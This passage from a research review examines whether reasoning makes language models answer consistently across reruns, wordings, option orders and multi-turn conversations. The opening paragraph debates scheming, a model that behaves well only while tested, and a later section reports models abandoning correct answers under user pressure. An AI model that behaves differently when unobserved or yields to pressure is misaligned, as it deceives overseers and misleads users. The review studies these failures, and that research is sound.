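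RobertM and Sohl-Dickstein still disagree about scheming. RobertM objects that the paper assumes away the possibility that a model behaves well only while people are testing it. Sohl-Dickstein replies that a schemer would consistently produce an outcome its developers don't want, so its failures would show up as bias. But if a model misbehaves only in contexts that nobody has tested, its misbehavior adds nothing to the measured bias or variance.

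Other critics accept the finding but want a finer measure. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that error-incoherence combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies. For GPQA, the Hot Mess researchers did report the effects of chance and of the worked examples separately, counting how many questions received more than one answer when they resampled and how many changed their majority answer when the examples changed. But with only three runs per set of examples, a majority can easily change by chance.

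### Preventing a model from stopping

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, forced models to reason past the point where they would have stopped. Whenever a model produced the marker that ends its reasoning, the software replaced it with the word "Wait", and the model continued. The researchers tested three small reasoning models derived from DeepSeek-R1 on three sets of math problems.

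Accuracy improved with a little extra reasoning but fell with much more. On GSM8K, the smallest model averaged 385 tokens of reasoning without intervention and got 82.2% of the problems right. Its accuracy rose to 87.3% at about 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000. One problem asked how much profit a man makes if he buys a house for $80,000, spends $50,000 on repairs and increases its value by 150%. The model normally gave the correct answer, $70,000, but after about 12,000 tokens it concluded that he had lost $10,000.

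Ghosal and colleagues also sampled several final answers after each added "Wait" and calculated their entropy, which is 0 when the model always gives the same answer and grows as its answers spread out. On MATH500, the smallest model's entropy rose from 0.02 at its normal length to 0.12 at about 5,000 tokens and 3.0 at about 16,000. Its accuracy started at 83.2%, rose by 1.5 percentage points, then fell to 78.3%.

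They argue that the early gain in accuracy is largely an illusion caused by the wider spread. In their simplified account, a model's answers form a bell curve, and the reward for an answer forms another bell curve centered on the best answer. If D is the distance between the two centers and s is the sum of the two variances, the expected reward is

[1/√(2πs)] · exp(−D²/(2s))

This is highest when s equals D². If the model's typical answer is far from the best one, widening the spread up to that point helps because more answers land close to the best one. Widening it further places too many answers far away. The formula shows that accuracy can rise without any improvement in reasoning, but it doesn't show that this happened in the experiments. The extra text may also have helped the model find some mistakes before it began to introduce new ones.

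The entropy figures are weak evidence about decisions, partly because they leave out any differences between separate chains of thought, as does the continuation variance in the refusal experiments. They also seem too high to describe the final numbers alone, and probably include differences in how the model worded its final response. If 78.3% of the answers were correct, an average entropy of 3.0 bits would require the wrong answers to be spread over more than a thousand different values per problem, and the spread would have to be even wider if the entropy is in nats.

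The fall in accuracy is easier to interpret, and other studies have also found it. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* by Gema and colleagues (2025) among several studies in which accuracy rises with reasoning length, peaks and then declines. But lower accuracy does not necessarily mean less consistent decisions, because a model becomes more consistent if longer reasoning leads it to the same mistake in every run.

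Extra reasoning may also have no effect on the answer. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes verbose overthinking, which wastes time but leaves the answer correct, from harmful overthinking, which makes a model less accurate. Two chains of the same length could therefore have opposite effects on agreement, depending on whether the model uses the extra text to confirm its answer or to replace it.

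Dividing extra tokens among several separate chains gives more accurate answers than using them all on one long chain. Ghosal and colleagues divided a 16,000-token budget among independent chains on GSM8K and took a majority vote. The smallest model's accuracy rose by 10.1% compared with its normal reasoning, whereas using the same budget for a single extended chain lowered it by 11.8%.

### Presence, natural length and forced length

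These results don't necessarily conflict with Althoubi's finding that wrong answers coincide more often when reasoning is on, because the studies changed different things and measured variation differently.

| What differs | What the study found | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Presence: reasoning is off or on | Althoubi: wrong answers coincide more often with reasoning on | The model still wrote worked solutions with reasoning off |
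| Natural length: the model reasons longer in some runs | Hägele and colleagues: variance makes up more of the error in longer runs | Trouble during a run may cause both the length and the variation |
| Requested budget: the developer asks for more reasoning | Hägele and colleagues: variance makes up slightly less of the error, except for Sonnet 4 | The companies do not publish how the settings work |
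| Forced length: software prevents the model from stopping | Ghosal and colleagues: responses spread out and accuracy eventually falls | The model continues from text it would not normally have written |

Althoubi proposes that reasoning concentrates a model's answers up to its natural stopping point, and that forcing it to continue spreads them out again. As evidence, Althoubi cites the very low entropy in the forced-length experiments before the software added any text. The proposal is consistent with both studies, but the low entropy doesn't confirm it, because entropy measured after a single chain could be low even if separate chains led to different answers. Ghosal and colleagues also had no condition with reasoning off, so their data can't show that reasoning concentrated the answers.

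Error-incoherence can rise even when wrong answers match more often. Suppose that with reasoning off, a model answers a question correctly half the time, and two wrong answers match with probability 0.3. With reasoning on, it is right 90% of the time, and two wrong answers match with probability 0.5. Two runs now agree about 82% of the time instead of 33%, but error-incoherence rises from about 68% to 93%. This is because the model now usually gives the correct answer, and its remaining errors are occasional departures from it.

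To compare all four kinds of change, an experimenter could give one model the same questions with reasoning off, with reasoning on at several budgets, and with software preventing the model from stopping. The experimenter would need many fresh runs per condition and would report accuracy and agreement separately. Using several wordings of each question would also show whether length affects cross-context agreement, which none of these studies measured on its own.

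Testing the effect of natural length requires a different method, because the experimenter doesn't choose which runs become long. One option is to cut the long runs on a question where the short runs typically ended and make the model answer immediately. If those early answers already vary as much as the final ones, the additional reasoning did not cause the variation. If the early answers mostly agree but the final ones don't, the later reasoning caused it.

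## Does reasoning remove the influence of wording, order and framing?

A model that gives the same answer every time it sees a prompt may still change that answer when someone reorders the options or describes the same facts differently. To test whether reasoning prevents this, an experimenter has to make these changes both with and without reasoning and compare how much the model's answers shift. Reasoning has mostly reduced the shift on questions with a correct answer that the model could work out. On judgment calls and evenly balanced choices, researchers have more often found that reasoning makes no reliable difference or increases the shift.

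### Thirty decisions in two versions

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave seven models 30 short management scenarios, five for each of six biases. Each scenario had a control version and a version with an added feature known to bias people. In the anchoring scenarios, for example, the added feature was a number that should not affect the estimate. The models answered on a 7-point or 11-point scale.

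The tests ran Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 each with reasoning on and off. They also compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and the thinking version of Qwen3 with its ordinary version. The models within each of these last two pairs have different weights, so only the Claude and GPT-5.1 comparisons use the same weights. Kraishan requested reasoning limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens and drew ten answers per prompt at each setting, totaling 12,350 calls at temperature 1.0.

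The bias score for one scenario is

s = k · (μ_T − μ_C) / (n − 1)

where μ_C is the average option number in the control version, μ_T is the average in the biased version, and n is the number of points on the scale. The constant k is +1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the direction typical of people. If the average answer on an 11-point scale rises from 5.0 to 6.6 and k is +1, the score is 0.16. The absolute value |s| gives the size of the shift regardless of direction.

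If there were only two options, |s| would be the difference between the two versions in the probability of choosing one of them. Its square would be the amount by which cross-context agreement falls below average within-context agreement. On a scale with more options, |s| measures this gap less precisely, because the two versions can have the same average answer even when the individual answers differ.

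### No smaller shifts with reasoning

The shifts were slightly larger with reasoning in all four model families. For GPT-5.1, they averaged 0.299 with reasoning and 0.243 without it. The pooled difference was +0.031 (95% confidence interval −0.010 to +0.074), so it could be due to chance. If reasoning does reduce the shifts, the reduction is probably small. The lower end of the interval is a reduction of 0.010, about 4% of the typical shift without reasoning (about 0.25).

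Random variation in a model's answers increases |s|. Suppose a model ignores the added feature completely, but its answers on an 11-point scale have a standard deviation of one point. With ten answers per version, the two averages will usually differ a little by chance, and |s| will average about 0.036, which is as large as the pooled difference between the models. If reasoning made repeated answers more varied, it could raise |s| on scenarios with weak effects without making the model more sensitive to the added feature. The added variation could also hide a small improvement.

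Kraishan also tested whether more reasoning led to smaller shifts by varying the limit on reasoning tokens, but the limits did not reliably control how much the models reasoned. Claude averaged 437, 575 and 620 reasoning tokens at the three positive limits, far below the higher limits. GPT-5.1 used 116–118 tokens at every positive limit, apparently because the relay service converted each limit to the same level of effort. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 averaged over 1,000 tokens even when asked for none. When the limit was 1,024 tokens, 79% of DeepSeek-R1's calls and 52% of Qwen3's exceeded it.

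Kraishan therefore compared the shifts with the number of tokens each model actually used, and found that no model's shifts reliably decreased as it used more. Claude provides the best test because its reasoning varied from none to several hundred tokens, and its shifts stayed about the same size. GPT-5.1's shifts grew with reasoning in one analysis, but that analysis in effect compared no reasoning with about 117 tokens. No model averaged more than about 3,400 tokens on any scenario, so the experiment didn't test much longer reasoning.

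### Shifts in the opposite direction

Most of the shifts went in the opposite direction to the human bias.

| Bias | Typical human tendency | Average score | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Estimates move toward an irrelevant number | +0.163 | 0.037 |
| Framing | Choices differ between descriptions of gains and losses | −0.336 | 0.010 |
| Loss aversion | Losses matter more than equal gains | −0.586 | 0.256 |
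| Confirmation | People favor evidence for what they already believe | −0.139 | 0.227 |
| Escalation of commitment | People persist with a failing plan they have invested in | −0.070 | 0.197 |
| Availability | Events seem likelier when examples come easily to mind | −0.035 | 0.256 |

With five scenarios per bias, only the anchoring and framing results are statistically reliable. Loss aversion has a much larger average than either, but its results varied so much across the five scenarios that the confidence interval includes zero.

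A test that counts only human-like errors would score the framing result as a success, even though the models' answers changed substantially between the two versions. Kraishan notes that earlier work by Knipper and colleagues found reasoning models more resistant to framing, which is compatible with a shift in the direction opposite to the human one. If the two versions should receive the same answer, a shift in either direction is a failure of cross-context agreement.

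The loss-aversion scenarios may not meet that condition. Kraishan treats the two versions of every scenario as containing the same relevant information, but also suggests that a chooser who maximizes expected value would produce the reversal seen in these scenarios. If so, the two versions should get different answers, and the shift is not an inconsistency. These scenarios account for roughly a third of the average shift, so including them affects the overall result.

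An instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring in all five scenarios that tested for it. The average reduction was only 0.015, or about 9% of the anchoring score, and was not statistically significant (p = 0.057). Kraishan contrasts this with longer reasoning, which did not reduce anchoring, but the evidence that the two methods differ is weak.

### Leading words in arithmetic questions

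Reasoning helped much more on questions that a model could answer by calculation. For *More or Less Wrong*, Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025) wrote 300 pairs of short arithmetic problems about two people, such as how much each spent in a week. The model had to say whether the second person's total was more than, less than or equal to the first's. Each pair had 14 prompts. Two were neutral, and the other 12 had a question or suggestive remark containing "more", "less" or "equal" near the beginning or the end.

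For each possible answer y, they calculated a directional error rate:

DirErr(y) = (wrong answers of y) / (questions where y would be wrong)

"More" was the correct answer to 87 of the 300 questions, which leaves 213 where it was wrong. If a model answers "more" to 85 of those 213, the rate is 40%.

Shafiei and colleagues tested larger and smaller models from the GPT-4o, Claude and Qwen2.5 families at temperature 0. When the models had to answer in one word, they wrongly answered "more" even when the prompt was neutral, at rates from 26% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 93% for Qwen2.5-3B. Adding the word "equal" to the prompt raised the rate of wrong "equal" answers from almost zero to as much as 94%.

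When the models reasoned freely before answering, most directional error rates fell below 30%. The leading words still had some effect, but much less than before, probably because the models calculated more of the answers correctly.

Reasoning was less effective when the models had to return it in JSON, a structured data format. Shafiei and colleagues found that models often solved the problem but then stated the result using the leading word. For example, a model might correctly find that Person B spent more, then write that Person A spent less and give "less" as its answer. In the free-form condition, GPT-4o-mini extracted the answer from the reasoning, which may have prevented some of these mistakes. The difference between the formats may therefore come partly from how the models reported their conclusions.

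Some of the remarks may also have acted as hints. With the cue at the end of the prompt, a remark containing "more" lowered Claude Sonnet 3.7's rate of wrong "more" answers from 46% to 25%, while one containing "less" raised it to 58%. In the researchers' example, the remark describes Person A's usual behavior, but the answer is about Person B. A model that takes the remark as evidence that Person A spent more would conclude that Person B spent less.

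Describing the second person by race or gender also changed the answers. When the prompt began with a remark containing "less", naming a racial or ethnic group raised Sonnet's rate of wrong "more" answers from 51% to 74–77%. Shafiei and colleagues tested these descriptions only with one-word answers, so their results don't show whether reasoning would reduce the effect.

### Moving the correct answer

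*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's accuracy depends on where the correct option appears. Eight models answered more than 14,000 MMLU questions four times, once with every correct answer at A and once each with every correct answer at B, C and D. The position gap is the difference between a model's highest and lowest accuracy across the four positions. All runs were at temperature 0 with the models' thinking mode off.

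Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt narrowed the gap in six of the eight models and reduced the average across all eight from about 8.0 percentage points to 3.5. The gap fell from 15.3 to 5.1 points for Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model, and from 8.1 to 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4. It stayed at 3.6 for GPT-5.2 and widened from 1.6 to 3.4 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

Worked examples in the prompt sometimes made the gap much larger. With five examples and no reasoning, Qwen3-1.7B had a gap of 56.9 points, compared with 5.5 when the examples included reasoning. For GPT-5.2, the gap was larger with reasoning (8.1 points) than without it (2.2).

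Gaps were large in some other languages even with the reasoning prompt. GPT-5.2's gap was 20.8 points in Chinese, compared with 3.6 in English, and Qwen3-32B's was 29.5 in Arabic, compared with 2.9 in English. Li and colleagues did not test the other languages without the reasoning prompt, so we don't know whether it helped there.

They conclude that models with a thinking mode are nearly immune to position bias, but they tested this mode only on DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4. V3.2's accuracy varied less across positions in thinking mode. V4 had little room to improve, since its accuracy gap between positions was already only 1.5 points with the reasoning prompt.

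Li and colleagues also had models find an answer in one of 20 documents, using 500 questions per language and five positions for the relevant document. Here too, thinking made the two DeepSeek models' accuracy more uniform across positions. But in English there was little to correct, because the gaps between positions without thinking were only 2.1 points for V3.2 and 2.7 for V4, or roughly 10 to 14 questions out of 500. The gaps in Arabic were larger, at just over 6 points for both models.

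Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which V3.2 did better with thinking on. Without thinking, the model had failed to reconcile conflicting documents in 38% of them and had not cited the most relevant document in 28%. They found no clear explanation for the rest.

A small position gap doesn't guarantee that a model gives the same answers in every order. Suppose a model gets 80% of questions right when the correct answer is at A and 80% right when it is at D. The gap is zero, but if the model misses a completely different set of questions each time, its answers change on 40% of all questions. Ding compared majority votes across shuffled options question by question, as described earlier, and found much more disagreement than a gap in average accuracy would suggest.

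### Judges that compare two responses

A judge model that compares two responses should choose the same one whichever comes first. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* tested this on 1,000 comparisons sampled from the RewardBench benchmark, using Qwen3-4B with thinking on and off. After the responses swapped places, the model's average score was 83.4% without thinking and 91.3% with thinking.

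Another test used a different model to lengthen the worse response, because judges often favor longer responses. The score rose from 73.9% to 83.5%. The paper calls these scores consistency in its text but accuracy in the table caption. If they are accuracy, an average of 91.3% over both orders still means that the judge chose the same response in both orders in at least 82.6% of comparisons, while an average of 83.4% guarantees only 66.8%.

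The position score improved most where thinking also made the judge much more accurate. On reasoning tasks, the position score rose from 76.4% to 96.4%, and the judge's accuracy in the main experiment rose from 77.1% to 96.1%. On ordinary chat, the position score stayed at 95.3% and accuracy rose by one point. This fits the explanation that reasoning reduces position effects by helping the judge identify the better response. The evidence is weaker if the position score also measures accuracy.

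Random sampling may also explain part of the gain. The judge ran at a temperature of 0.7 without thinking and 0.6 with it, so its verdict could change between runs even when the order stayed the same. If thinking made verdicts more repeatable, they would also match more often when the order was swapped, even if position influenced them just as much.

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) reached a less favorable conclusion in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*. They compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and Llama 3.3 70B with a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. They report that, on four datasets of human preferences between two responses, reasoning models acting as judges favored the response that came last.

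Their figures show that DeepSeek-V3 favored the last option more strongly than DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did. Averaged over the four datasets, V3 chose the better response 55% of the time when that response came first and 89% when it came second, a gap of 34 percentage points. For R1, the figures were 70% and 81%, a gap of 11 points.

Yet R1's verdicts were not more stable. On average, 82% stayed the same when the researchers fixed the position of the better response, compared with 85% for V3. The temperature was 0.7, so some of these changes were probably due to chance. A judge can have a smaller overall preference for one position and still change its verdict just as often, if changes in opposite directions mostly cancel out.

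Wang and colleagues also found that inserting a phrase such as "wait, let me think about it" between two options made reasoning models more likely to choose the later one. They suggest that these models learned in training to trust text that looks like reflection. This would be a new way for irrelevant text to affect the decision. In the experiments on judges' rating distributions described earlier, brief explanations also made severe position bias more common.

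### False majorities and false authorities

The same study tested whether judges changed their verdict when the prompt claimed that most people, or an authority, supported the wrong answer. The table gives the average percentage of verdicts that stayed the same.

| Added claim and type of question | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 70B trained on R1's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
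| False majority, preferences | 67% | 77% | 61% | 67% |
| False majority, math and chemistry | 75% | 82% | 60% | 48% |
| False authority, preferences | 91% | 90% | 94% | 83% |
| False authority, factual questions | 55% | 80% | 55% | 39% |

The false-majority averages for factual questions leave out history and psychology because each reasoning model's published results are the same for both subjects, which suggests a copying error.

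On factual questions, DeepSeek-R1 was more robust than its ordinary counterpart, but the Llama model trained on R1's reasoning was less robust than the original Llama. On preference questions, both reasoning models were less swayed than their counterparts by a false claim of majority support. Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that reasoning models are more robust on factual questions, and they report no advantage for reasoning on preference questions.

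These comparisons are noisy. Without any added claim, the Llama model trained on R1's reasoning scored 37% on math in the majority experiment and 57% in the authority experiment, so small differences between models are hard to interpret. The models being compared also have different weights.

### Choosing between risky portfolios

The clearest case of reasoning making an irrelevant feature more influential comes from choices with no correct answer. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked models to choose between two investment portfolios, A and B, each with an expected return and a standard deviation (a measure of risk). They then repeated each choice with the portfolios' positions swapped.

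Their measure is the model's log-odds of choosing the option labeled A, which come directly from the scores it gives the two labels. If g is the log-odds in the original order and g′ is the log-odds after the swap, then

position effect = (g + g′)/2

content effect = (g − g′)/2

Suppose g is 3 and g′ is 1. The position effect is then 2 and the content effect is 1. The model favors the label A in both orders, so it favors a different portfolio each time.

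Buchanan and Foster compared four small models' immediate answers with their answers when prompted to explain their reasoning first. The position bias in the table is the average position effect. We can use it to calculate how often a model would choose A if both portfolios were equally attractive to it.

| Model | Position bias, immediate answer → with reasoning | Chance of choosing A between equally attractive portfolios |
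|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 → 2.63 | 54% → 93% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.38 → 1.52 | 59% → 82% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 → 2.13 | 67% → 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.30 → −1.14 | 58% → 24% |

Reasoning also made the models respond more strongly to differences in return and risk, so their choices became more deterministic. But the influence of an option's position grew even more. When Llama answered immediately, being listed first affected its choice as much as an extra 4.5 percentage points of expected return, with the risk term in Buchanan and Foster's formula held constant. When it reasoned before answering, the effect was equivalent to 14.4 points. The equivalent value rose from 3.9 to 6.4 points for Ministral and from 2.9 to 8.2 for Gemma.

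This is the harmful form of sharpening described at the start of the report. If Llama finds two portfolios equally attractive, reasoning raises the estimated chance that it picks the same one twice from about 50% to 87% when the order stays the same, but lowers it from about 50% to 13% when the order is reversed.

The result for Qwen3-8B is less reliable than the others. Without reasoning, its position bias was +0.30 on one set of portfolios but about −0.99 on randomly chosen sets, so the apparent reversal may depend on which portfolios the researchers used. The other three models gave similar results on both kinds of set. Buchanan and Foster don't report standard errors for the runs with reasoning or say how they combined different chains of thought.

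They suggest that reasoning may introduce new path dependence or rationalize an existing preference for one position. The results fit both explanations.

### Close choices and different wordings

Position had the most influence when the two portfolios were close in value. Buchanan and Foster tested seven open-weight models giving immediate answers, with 180 pairs of portfolios per model for each type of choice. When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, every model chose it in both orders. When one portfolio had a higher return and the other had a lower risk, the models chose the same position in both orders for 14% of pairs. This rose to 42% when the portfolios were equally attractive according to the estimated preferences.

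Wording also changed the models' attitudes to risk. Ministral was more than twice as averse to risk under the main prompt, which presented the options in full sentences, as under a more compact version with the same figures. For example, one portfolio might have a 6% return and a 20% standard deviation, and another a 14% return and a 40% standard deviation. Buchanan and Foster estimate that Ministral would choose the safer portfolio about 67% of the time under the main prompt and 44% under the compact one.

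Buchanan and Foster found that adding a third portfolio, worse than both of the original two, changed the relative odds of choosing those two in all 12 models they tested. They did not repeat this test or the wording test with reasoning, so their evidence about reasoning covers only position.

### What explains the different results?

Three possible explanations are the type of question, the size of the model, and whether the reasoning comes from a prompt or from training.

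| Study | Is there a correct answer? | Source of reasoning | Result with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafiei and colleagues | Yes | Prompt | Fewer errors toward leading words |
| Li and colleagues, option order | Yes | Prompt | Smaller position gap in six of eight models |
| Li and colleagues, thinking mode | Yes | Training | More uniform accuracy across positions |
| *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* | For many comparisons | Training | Higher scores when position or length changed |
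| Wang and colleagues | For some datasets | Training | Better or worse, depending on the model |
| Kraishan | No | Training | No reliable change |
| Buchanan and Foster | No | Prompt | Larger position bias |

Neither model size nor whether the reasoning was prompted or trained explains why reasoning helped in some tests but not others. Prompted reasoning helped with arithmetic and academic questions but not with portfolios, and trained reasoning helped Qwen3-4B as a judge but not the models in Kraishan's scenarios. Qwen3-4B has 4 billion parameters, fewer than any of the four models whose portfolio choices got worse, while the much larger DeepSeek-R1 showed no reliable improvement in Kraishan's test. Small models do often have more room to improve, because they start with larger position gaps.

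The type of question best explains the results. Reasoning can help a model give the same answer in different contexts by leading it to the correct one, as it can across repeated runs of one prompt, but an evenly balanced choice has no correct answer. Madur's small test on moral scenarios doesn't settle the matter, because nearly all the paraphrases already received matching verdicts without reasoning, which left little room for improvement.

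But the type of question doesn't fully explain the results. On datasets of human preferences, DeepSeek-R1 favored the last option less than DeepSeek-V3 did, and training on R1's reasoning made Llama easier to mislead on factual questions. The studies also changed different features of the prompt. A model can use an anchor or a false claim about majority opinion as evidence in its chain of thought, while the order of two options gives it nothing to discuss.

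The studies also used different measures, which adds to the uncertainty. Most studies of questions with correct answers measured errors or accuracy, which improve whenever a model becomes more capable. Kraishan measured how much the model's choice changed, as did Buchanan and Foster. The amount of reasoning also varied, from about 117 tokens for GPT-5.1 in Kraishan's scenarios to well over 1,000 for DeepSeek-R1.

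A better test would use one model and one format for both types of question, which the portfolio experiment could do with a small change. In some pairs, one portfolio would be better in both return and risk, but the model would have to calculate the figures to see it. In others, the two would be equally attractive. The experimenter would run every pair many times in both orders, with reasoning on and off. If the effect of reasoning depends on the type of question, reasoning should make the model choose the same portfolio in both orders more often for the first kind of pair but not for the second.

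## Does reasoning keep a decision stable through a conversation?

One user might give a model a whole problem at once, while another gives half of it, reads the model's guess, corrects a detail and then asks the same final question. The conversation so far is part of the starting context, so both users should get the same answer if they have supplied the same facts. Most reasoning models hold on to a correct answer under pressure better than an older non-reasoning model does. But in the best-known experiment on tasks supplied in pieces, the reasoning models did no better than non-reasoning ones.

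### When history should change the answer

Earlier messages in a conversation often contain information that should affect later answers, such as a nut allergy the user mentions before asking for a recipe. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) compared answers to the last message of a conversation with and without the earlier turns, and estimated that 44.7% differed materially. The answer with full history scored higher in 36.2% of cases and lower in 6.0%, so most of these changes were improvements.

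Deleting the whole history removes the user's facts along with the model's own replies. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) therefore proposes keeping the final message fixed and comparing three histories: the full conversation, the user's messages alone, and nothing. The difference between the first two shows what the model's own replies contribute. *Same Evidence, Different Answers* (2026) supplies the standard for judging that difference. If a conversation h and a single prompt c contain the same evidence from the user, the model should give each answer a with the same probability:

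p(a | h) = p(a | c)

### One task, whole or in pieces

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) split 600 benchmark instructions into short pieces. In one math problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out when he will have 60. In the conversation version, the first message asks only how long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and later messages supply the numbers. GPT-4o-mini simulated the user and chose which piece to reveal next.

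Fifteen models attempted the tasks ten times in each of three formats: the original instruction, the instruction reworded as a list of pieces in one prompt, and the same pieces given one per turn. Performance with the list was 95.1% of its level with the original instruction, so the rewording did little harm. When the pieces came one per turn, performance fell by an average of 39%, even though models could make several attempts and the conversation ended as soon as one was correct. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting the instruction across two turns was enough to lower performance.

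Laban and Hayashi divide the loss into two parts. *Aptitude* is a model's 90th-percentile score over repeated runs of one instruction, and *unreliability* is the gap between its 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16% while unreliability rose by 112%. The models could usually still do the task on a good run, but their scores varied much more from run to run. The fall in aptitude is small partly because of how aptitude is defined. On a pass/fail task, a model that succeeds in half its runs gets the same aptitude score as one that always succeeds.

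Unreliability here combines the two kinds of disagreement, because the simulated user's wording also varied between runs. Setting the temperature to 0 cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 points to 2.8 when it received the original instruction whole. When it received the task in pieces, unreliability remained at about 30 points, even with the simulated user also at temperature 0. Laban and Hayashi attribute this to tiny early differences that lead to larger ones in later turns. This resembles the path dependence found within a single chain of thought, but on a larger scale. Testing GPT-4o only on complete prompts at temperature 0 would have missed almost all of this instability.

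The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, kept 64.1% and 60.8% of their original performance, similar to GPT-4.1 (61.8%) and GPT-4o (57.9%). The reasoning models' replies were on average 33% longer than the other models'. Longer replies tended to contain more assumptions, which a model could later confuse with the user's requirements. This could plausibly explain the reasoning models' drop in performance, but the experiment did not compare the same model with and without reasoning.

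Later measurements have found similar losses. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept only about 60% of their single-prompt performance. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test on newer models and found a loss of 33%, though some models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 kept at least 85% accuracy in every multi-turn coding condition. Across its eight models and four kinds of task, however, accuracy fell by 36.3 percentage points when a task was spread over several turns. It fell by another 4.4 points when the conversation included discussion that changed neither the task nor the correct answer, which clearly shows that models can decide the same task differently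 in different contexts.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that models misjudge what the user wants rather than lack the ability to do the task. *Found in Conversation* (2026) offers some support for this view, since training models on their own single-prompt behavior closed much of the gap. Under either explanation, how the model received the facts affected the result.

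### The model's own earlier replies

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) compared giving models the full conversation history with giving them only the user's messages. Three models without reasoning training solved 48 math problems that were presented in pieces. Including the models' own replies lowered GPT-4o-mini's final accuracy from 89.6% to 68.8% and Mistral-7B's from 35.4% to 6.3%. Llama 4 Scout's drop from 95.8% to 85.4% was not statistically significant. Mistral tended to keep asking for more information after it had everything it needed. The full history was also longer, which may explain some of the lost accuracy.

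A reminder at the end of a conversation helps only partly. When Laban and Hayashi added a final message that repeated every piece of the task, GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1 to 76.6, but it scored 90.9 when given the same list in a fresh prompt. The earlier conversation was therefore still affecting its answers.

In a second experiment, Şenol had models track quantities such as warehouse stock through 100 turns. When the models were given the full history, accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within twenty turns. Replacing the history with a correct summary of the current state kept accuracy 52–59 percentage points higher. Agreement between repeated answers fell far less than accuracy did, although Şenol had complete agreement data only for GPT-4o-mini. If the history contains a wrong stock figure, every new run can start from it and reach the same wrong total. Rerunning the last turn would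 then show high within-context agreement without revealing the error.

### Pushing back on a correct answer

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, tested whether nine reasoning models would abandon correct answers when a user challenged them. They asked 700 factual multiple-choice questions and followed each correct answer with eight challenges in random order, none of which gave a factual reason to change the answer. The simulated user asked "Are you sure?", disagreed, suggested a wrong answer, expressed hurt, insulted the model, claimed expertise, claimed that most people disagreed, or pretended that the model had agreed to a wrong answer.

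| Model | Conversations in which the answer stayed correct throughout | Average accuracy after the challenges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95% | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 94% | 98.9% |
| Grok-3 | 93% | 97.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 96.3% |
| Grok-4.1 | 86% | 97.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 96.5% |
| Qwen-3 | 80% | 95.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60% | 89.9% |
| Claude 4.5 | 48% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o (ordinary model) | not reported | 91.3% |

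Li and colleagues conclude that eight of the nine were more consistent than GPT-4o. Their score gives the answer after the first follow-up challenge a weight of 1, the second γ, the third γ² and so on, with γ below one half. A wrong answer after the first challenge therefore lowers the score more than wrong answers after all the later ones combined. DeepSeek-R1 scores as more consistent than GPT-4o despite its lower average accuracy because its errors came late: it was right 98.3% of the time after the first challenge but only 86.3% after the eighth. On unweighted average accuracy, seven of the nine beat GPT-4o.

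GPT-4o is also an older model with different weights, so the comparison can't show that reasoning caused the improvement. The reasoning models differed greatly from one another. Claude 4.5 gave up a correct answer at least once in more than half of its conversations, while GPT-OSS-120B did so in about one in twenty. Other parts of their training, including any training against sycophancy, may matter more than whether they reason.

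Li and colleagues sorted the failures by the kind of challenge that caused them.

| Failure type | Challenges that count toward it | Conversations | Share of failures | Share of the eight challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-doubt | Simple question, disagreement | 338 | 31% | 25% |
| Social conformity | Claimed expert, claimed majority, false agreement | 337 | 30% | 38% |
| Emotional susceptibility | Hurt feelings, insult | 278 | 25% | 25% |
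| Suggestion hijacking | Suggested wrong answer | 155 | 14% | 13% |

Li and colleagues also list 239 cases of "reasoning fatigue", in which answers became unstable in later rounds. For all nine models, this number equals the number of conversations in which the answer switched between right and wrong at least three times. The totals show that these conversations are already counted under another type, so the table leaves the category out. With it included, self-doubt and social conformity make up the reported 50% of failures.

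The shares are close to what eight equally effective challenges would produce, so the ranking of failure types is weak evidence about why models give in. Li and colleagues report that suggesting a wrong answer had the highest or second-highest success rate against every model. This is hard to reconcile with their counts, in which it caused only 2 of Grok-3's 39 failures and 9 of Qwen-3's 128. Grok-4.1 was clearly vulnerable to it, with 44 of its 92 failures. Claims of expertise had the least effect on most models, while claims about the majority worked especially well on Claude 4.5.

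### Why confidence scores did not help

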